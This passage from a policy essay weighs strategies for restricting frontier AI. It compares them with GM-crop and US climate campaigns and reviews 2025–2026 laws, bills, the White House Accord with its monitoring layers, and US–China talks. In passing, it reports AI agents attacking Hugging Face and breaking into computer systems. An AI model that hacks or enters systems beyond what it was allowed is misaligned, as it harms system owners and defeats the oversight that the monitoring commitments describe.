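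AI resembles GM crops in that a few distrusted companies control the technology. The European campaign also won without proof that GM food had harmed anyone, so AI campaigners may not need a catastrophe to win restrictions. But a supermarket could replace GM soy with something just as good, whereas a business that gives up the best AI model may have to accept a worse one. Many people use AI because they find it helpful, while hardly anyone sought out GM soy. GM crops also spread slowly because they need field trials and a growing season, so regulators could act before farmers had planted much.

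The most important difference is in what the campaigners wanted. Europeans who didn't want to eat GM food could avoid it even if Americans kept growing it. But a ban on selling frontier models in Europe would do very little to reduce the risk of extinction if companies kept training them in California and China. Europe also didn't have to worry that rejecting GM crops would give a rival a military advantage.

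### Two American climate laws

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives voted 219–212 to cap greenhouse gas emissions. The government would have issued a shrinking number of permits, which companies could buy and sell. Opponents called the plan a tax on energy, and the country was still suffering from the financial crisis. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, dropped it without a vote.

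Environmental groups had bargained with large companies over the cap, hoping that a deal among insiders would get it through Congress. The political scientist Theda Skocpol later argued that they had neglected to organise ordinary voters while conservative activists were organising opposition. Her argument suggests that Leicht's quiet strategy could fail in the same way, at least when a law imposes visible costs.

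Democrats tried a different approach in 2022. The Inflation Reduction Act offered roughly $370 billion, much of it as tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make them, and set no general limit on emissions. President Biden presented it as a law about jobs, American industry and lower bills. It passed the Senate without a Republican vote, with the vice president breaking a 50–50 tie.

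The hopeful message may have helped to win the last few votes for the 2022 law, but comparing the law with the cap can't show how much, because the voting rules and energy prices also differed. Democrats passed the law under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, and it would have failed under the 60-vote rule that stopped the cap. They held 59 Senate seats for much of 2010, so a simple majority might have been enough for the cap as well. Solar panels and batteries had also become far cheaper by 2022.

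The budget procedure also made the law easier to undo. In July 2025 Republicans used it to end the tax credits for electric cars after September and for home solar panels after December. They also set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects but kept support for nuclear power and energy storage. Much of the investment had gone to Republican districts, and in 2024 eighteen House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits. Only two House Republicans voted against the 2025 law. The benefits had persuaded some Republicans to defend the credits, but not to break with their party, and most voters had heard little about the 2022 law.

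The harms of climate change are visible but gradual. Emissions come from millions of companies and households, so a cap has to cover far more people and companies than a limit on a few AI developers would. Competition with China helped the case for American battery factories, but in AI it is an argument for building frontier models faster. AI also changes quickly. A factory built during three years of tax credits can keep making batteries after the credits end, but three years is long enough for several generations of AI models.

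Clean energy can do the same job as fossil fuels, so each solar farm can replace some electricity from coal. AI has no comparable substitute. Government funding for medical AI doesn't cancel a training run for a more dangerous system, and it may help pay for one.

### Which lessons carry over

People can choose precedents to fit a conclusion they have already reached. The nuclear freeze campaign drew a million people to Central Park but then lost a Senate vote, so both supporters and opponents of a pause can cite it. A campaign's outcome can also have many possible explanations, which makes the problem worse. A case study of GM food by Sentience Institute, an advocacy research group, lists at least ten possible lessons, from the early choice of a single name for the technology to the structure of the supply chain.

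A researcher who compares three campaigns on ten yes-or-no features will nearly always find one that seems to explain which campaigns succeeded, even if none of the features mattered. If chance alone decides which campaign has which feature, each feature has a 1 in 4 chance of being present in every success and absent from every failure, or the reverse. The chance that at least one of the ten fits one of these patterns is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent.

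People also remember large campaigns and forget those that drew little support, so famous cases make campaigning look more effective than it usually is. Comparisons such as Schurman and Munro's are less prone to this bias because they include a similar movement that failed. Researchers could also write down which features of AI they expect to matter before they study the next campaign. With only three cases, the most reliable lessons are those that follow from how legislatures and markets work, regardless of the technology.

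A popular demand can force politicians to respond, but the politicians write the text. The House turned the proposed nuclear freeze into a text that permitted new weapons, and its members could still tell voters that they had supported a freeze. Campaigners for an AI pause could see their demand weakened in the same way, so they need their own draft and experts who can defend it in negotiations. Leicht is right that such details need expert attention, although the freeze campaign also suggests that officials may not start that work until the public forces them to.

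A law's survival also depends on who can undo it. European restrictions lasted because many governments could block a change, while the climate credits depended on one party keeping its majority. In the US Senate, opponents of an ordinary law usually need 60 votes to repeal it, but they can end a tax credit with 51. A bipartisan rule on testing frontier models would therefore be harder to pass than a subsidy for beneficial AI, but more likely to survive the next election.

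Investment redirects a technology only when the new product replaces the old one, so public money for safer AI would have to come with a restriction, such as the gates in Keep The Future Human.

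## What each strategy has obtained in AI policy so far

Governments have so far done little to restrict AI companies and have mostly asked them for information. The results are a mix of binding laws, commitments that companies can drop, and mere statements. A bill that has not passed is closer to a statement than to a law, although it shows what some politicians are now willing to propose.

| Result | Kind | What it does | Who pressed for it |
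|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote on state AI laws, July 2025 | Vote on a binding law | Leaves states free to regulate | Child safety groups, artists, governors, populist conservatives |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Binding law | Requires disclosure and incident reports | Expert groups and a state senator, after a stricter bill failed |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Binding law, from 2027 | Requires disclosure and incident reports | Two state legislators, with safety groups and parents |
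| City limits on data centres | Binding, but local | Restrict construction | Residents |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Bill | Would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Progressives and some AI company employees |
| Senate negotiations, 2026 | Draft | Would let the government block unsafe models | Leaders of both parties |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Promises safety checks and outside audits | Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and the White House |
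| US–China channel, September 2026 | Diplomatic agreement | Shares information about incidents | The two governments |
| America's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Statement of policy | Promotes AI and recommends some safety research | The Trump administration |

None of the laws in the table limits how capable a model a company may train. The Trump administration's ban on Anthropic's Fable went further than any of them, though another administration could undo it.

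### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made this moratorium a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected because her state had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for performers and child safety.

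The agreement lasted about a day. Child safety groups attacked it, as did Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis on Bannon's programme, *War Room*. Blackburn withdrew, saying the moratorium could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

The margin makes the campaign look stronger than it was, since even Cruz voted to remove his own moratorium once it had clearly lost. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for removal, so opponents needed only four Republicans. Josh Hawley of Missouri had already spoken against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors had asked Congress to drop it. Blackburn's change of mind may have decided the outcome, and Bannon probably helped persuade her, but the moratorium could have failed without either of them.

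Groups with different reasons worked to block the moratorium. AI safety groups opposed it, and Bannon is worried about superintelligence, but the arguments that persuaded senators were mostly about children, artists and states' rights. Neither a demand for a pause nor a vision of a good future played much part.

The vote didn't restrict any company, but it left the industry facing the prospect of different rules in 50 states, which gave it a reason to want a federal law. Supporters of a moratorium tried again in December 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the industry still needs Congress to override them, and safety advocates can ask for something in return.

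### Two laws about disclosure

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. The law also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, one of the few constructive measures in any of these laws, but the legislature would have to fund it separately.

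SB 53 is the best result so far for narrow expert advocacy. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier and asked a panel of experts for advice. Their report emphasised transparency, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, then wrote SB 53, a milder bill that followed much of the report. Encode, the youth group Leicht admires, co-sponsored the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it. But a loud public fight over SB 1047 had forced the question on Newsom, and without it he might not have convened the experts.

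Several leading companies already published safety plans voluntarily, so much of what SB 53 requires would have existed anyway. The law makes it harder to stop publishing them. It doesn't make companies keep any particular promise, as Anthropic showed in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. Under SB 53, a company that makes an important change to its plan has to publish the new version and its reasons. The public can therefore learn through a disclosure law that a company has dropped a conditional pause, but such a law can't make the company reinstate it.

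The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was close to a conditional pause on deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million, and brought the text close to California's. A new state office will oversee companies, which will have to report incidents within 72 hours.

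The House had weakened the nuclear freeze in much the same way. Campaigners for RAISE still had some influence, because they got a law and Hochul signed it eight days after Trump's order against state regulation. But they lost the only part of the bill that could have stopped a model's release.

Disclosure requirements may lead to further regulation. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up another California law, which calls for independent oversight of AI companies. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents, and perhaps Newsom's presidential hopes, did more to prompt the order than any one campaign. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, another possible candidate, published a plan for regulating AI the week Cappelletti was writing.

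The European Union's AI Act requires more than either state law. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, before any large public campaign about extinction, though lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later. Safety advocates helped argue for those rules, but the act itself would have come about without their help.

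### The bills in Congress

A federal bill now includes the demand for a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders floated a ban on superintelligence on 3 September 2026, according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026). That was more than a week before the heads of three AI companies called for a slowdown, so he wasn't following their lead. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas presented the bill on 23 September.

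It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before a company could deploy such a system. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The pause would have a clearer end than under Elmore and De Simone's list of conditions, because a department can publish rules on a particular day. But a president could cut the pause short by appointing officials who would write weak rules quickly, or prolong it for years by delaying the rules.

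The definition is also hard to apply. As Cappelletti describes it, superintelligence includes any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A regulator would need a test to tell, before anyone built a system, whether it would have this second ability. Several employees of AI companies support the bill and could help write the test. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that with superintelligence "we shouldn't be playing such games".

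Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Campaigners for a pause can still count it as a result, since no member of Congress had proposed anything like it in 2023, but it is unclear how much they contributed. Sanders had been talking about the existential threat from AI since at least April, and he connects it with his older complaint about the power of rich companies. In June he had proposed a tax on AI companies' stock to create a public wealth fund. His complaint about corporate power might have been enough to lead him to AI.

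More powerful legislators were negotiating a milder bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of 11 September on talks between Senate majority leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests, and they had published no text.

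Fournes would expect a demand for a ban to make a bill like this look reasonable. That is possible given the dates, but they offer little support for it. Cruz's committee had scheduled and then cancelled a meeting to work on AI legislation before the August recess, so he had probably begun work before Sanders mentioned a ban. The senators were already negotiating when Amodei published his essay, so the essay can't have started the talks. The July attack on Hugging Face came early enough to have influenced them.

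The draft would also override state AI laws, which Cruz wanted in 2025, but this time he would have to give something in exchange. A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan contains a similar trade. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

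Whether such a trade is good for safety depends on its terms. A federal power to block a release would do more for safety than California's disclosure rules, since it could stop a dangerous model everywhere in the country. But if negotiators weakened that power to win votes and kept the override of state laws, the country could end up with less regulation than it has now, and the campaigners who won the 99–1 vote would have lost its benefit. They need to decide in advance which federal duties would justify giving up state laws, and Leicht's experts are more useful for that than a crowd.

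*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) refers to dozens of bills in both chambers to regulate the industry or help it grow. Any that haven't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Sanders and Casar would lose little, because their bill was mainly a statement of what they want. The Senate negotiators could lose more if a change in the balance of power makes one side think it can get a better deal.

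### Limits on data centres

Local campaigns against data centres have obtained binding restrictions on what AI companies can build, which national campaigns have not. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The same month, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year. The campaigns' effect is unusually easy to identify, because residents filled a meeting and the council then voted the way they wanted.

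Refusing a data center affects the town much more than it affects AI. Tucson's developer moved the project to land outside the city and changed the cooling system to use less water. A company that can apply in several places can still build unless all of them refuse. If five towns decide independently and each has an even chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Refusals still delay the company and cost it money, but they would have to cover whole states or regions to slow frontier training.

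These campaigns have also pushed companies towards paying communities. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that after the executives met Trump on 29 September, he said they had agreed to do more for local schools or to reduce energy costs. He predicted that data centres would become "very popular". If he is right, local opposition will have improved some towns' schools without affecting existential risk, though residents who were worried about their electricity bills might consider that a success.

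### From rejecting a slowdown to signing an accord

Trump rejected the executives' call for a slowdown within two days, when reporters asked him about it on 13 September. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him saying that "whoever wins with AI wins" and blaming "negative forces" for raising things that won't happen. He did allow that "we can put guardrails". Three days earlier he had dismissed fears of extinction outright.

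On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI in general. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks they accepted:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release;
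- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all the others.

The companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. The text acknowledges that governments may one day make these measures law, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called the text "morally binding". Earlier the same day, he had promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

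The original Accord had no penalties or timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

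It is also unclear what standard an auditor would have to meet. Avani Desai, the head of Schellman, which sells AI assurance services, calls this a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would gain from a requirement to use accredited auditors, but the problem is real because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

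The Accord adds least to the commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to let outside evaluators in. It adds more for Meta. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to be audited two weeks after refusing to join his rivals in a slowdown, which is a point in favour of modest demands. But Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign even this modest agreement, though leaders from both companies attended the White House lunch.

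The Accord promises testing but does not restrict development, so a company could train a much more capable model while its auditor is still writing the first report. The public also won't see what the auditors find unless the companies choose to publish it. The administration's approach had already raised concerns about secrecy. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that supports an executive order of 2 June.

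### Talks with China

Campaigners for a treaty have obtained even less in writing, though the US and Chinese governments are talking. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). When Xi came to Washington in September, he called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), which the two countries are to use for handling incidents.

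Trump said afterwards that he hadn't wanted to do more, "because we're leading". Plan A's critics foresaw that the leading country would see an agreement as a loss. In September the only visible reluctance was American, whereas the usual objection to a pause is that other countries wouldn't agree to one.

The September talks produced one practical arrangement, a channel for incidents. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Nobody has shown that Western campaigners influenced Xi, and the incidents gave both governments a reason to want such a channel anyway.

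### What optimistic programmes have bought

Governments that emphasise AI's benefits have obtained much of what they wanted, but little of it concerns safety. The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* summarises the plan as a strategy to speed up private innovation, build infrastructure and extend American leadership, and describes winning the AI race as an economic and national security imperative.

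The plan does recommend safety measures: research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, federal evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, and better screening of people who order synthetic DNA. These are sensible, and the DNA screening is the kind of defence Buterin wants. But the plan provides no budget for them. Its optimism may have made it easier for a sceptical administration to accept these measures, but its case for them is based on the danger of weapons and foreign enemies, not the promise of prosperity.

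International summits show what can happen when the argument puts opportunity before safety. The first, in Britain in 2023, concentrated on safety. In Paris in 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios put it in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The declaration from that 2026 summit, held in New Delhi, stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which G20 ministers issued in September, opens with productivity, factories and economic growth.

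These are statements too, and the 2023 safety declaration wasn't binding either. But the 2023 summit did lead to lasting institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the same surge in concern, tests frontier models and in 2025 launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Warnings about catastrophe therefore helped to obtain public money for constructive work.

The positive visions that safety advocates prefer have not yet had a fair trial. Trump's programme promises the benefits without the restriction, whereas Keep The Future Human makes one depend on the other, and no government has adopted a programme like that. The record does show that politicians readily accept the promise of benefits, so advocates who also want the restriction need to make sure politicians can't adopt one without the other.

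### Who caused the Accord?

Supporters of almost every strategy can claim credit for the White House Accord. Campaigners had demanded a pause, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, three chief executives had asked for a slowdown, and AI agents had been breaking into computers. All of this came before the Accord on 29 September, so it is hard to credit any one cause.

The first step is to put the events in order and discard anything that came too late.

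| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Pew finds that 63 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly |
| 2 June | Trump's order on frontier AI, with a voluntary framework to follow |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; AI company employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 3 September | Sanders floats a ban on superintelligence |
| By 12 September | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI back a slowdown |
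| 13 September | Trump rejects one |
| 17 September | About two dozen people protest in San Francisco |
| Week of 24 September | Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson talk at the state dinner for Xi |
| 29 September | The Accord |
| 30 September | Quinnipiac publishes its poll |
| 20 October | The national walkout |

The walkout and Quinnipiac's poll can't explain the Accord. Public opinion had hardly changed since February, so it can't easily explain the timing, and protests before the Accord were small.

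*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes who wrote the accord, drawing on reports by Semafor and Politico. The reports cite at least eight sources between them, though some may be counted twice. In this account, the idea came from Zuckerberg's conversation with Johnson. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

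So the accord's chief author was an executive who opposed a slowdown, which rules out the simplest explanation, that campaigners persuaded the president. Zuckerberg may have had several reasons for wanting an accord. The incidents had frightened people, and Meta had disclosed one of its own. His rivals' proposals might have become the basis for a law if he hadn't offered an alternative. Industry leaders were also preparing for a Congress under Democratic control, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026), and companies that already had auditors could argue that they didn't need regulators.

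The Accord's promise about models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways closely matches the summer's incidents, a connection Mascellino also makes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also treats the Accord as Washington's answer to those failures. The outside evaluators resemble Amodei's first step, but Zuckerberg and his lawyers could have copied the arrangement from public companies, which already have internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee for their accounts. Nothing in the text resembles a pause, a speed limit or a ban.

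The hardest step is to imagine the same month with one cause missing. Suppose the Accord had a probability p₁ of happening as things were, and p₀ if a particular cause had been absent. If that cause could only have helped, the chance that the Accord depended on it is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

As an invented example, suppose p₁ is 42 percent but would have been 40 percent without any protests, 20 percent without the executives' call for a slowdown and 10 percent without the incidents. The chance that the Accord depended on the protests is then 2/42, or about 5 percent. For the executives' call it is 22/42, or about 52 percent, and for the incidents 32/42, or about 76 percent.

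These add up to 133 percent because the causes overlap. The executives spoke partly because of the incidents, so the Accord could have depended on both. Campaigners, executives and journalists can therefore each honestly claim a large share of the credit, and a funder who adds up their claims will count the same result more than once.

Nobody knows the probabilities, but there is some evidence about p₀. The administration was already working on voluntary reviews of frontier models in June, before the Hugging Face attack. In July 2023, seven AI companies had made voluntary promises to President Biden, including to test their systems before release. American presidents of both parties seem to like such agreements, which require little from them and no votes in Congress. Some voluntary accord might have come within a year or two anyway, though it would probably have been vaguer and lacked the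 clause on hacking.

The pause campaign could still have helped indirectly. Amodei and Altman may have found it easier to ask for a slowdown because other people had spent three years asking for more, and their request may have made auditing look like a moderate compromise to Zuckerberg and Trump. This is a reasonable guess about how the Overton window works. It would be much better supported if someone at the lunch said that a ban or pause had come up as the alternative, or if an early draft of the Accord showed what its drafters were trying to avoid.

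Future results may be easier to judge. If the companies hire auditors by 31 December, the deadline and the White House's attention will explain most of it. If one of them misses the date and then complies after its own employees protest or a state opens an inquiry, the order of events will be much stronger evidence of who has influence. Campaigners could make this easier to judge by writing down now what they expect each company to do without further pressure, then comparing that with what happens.
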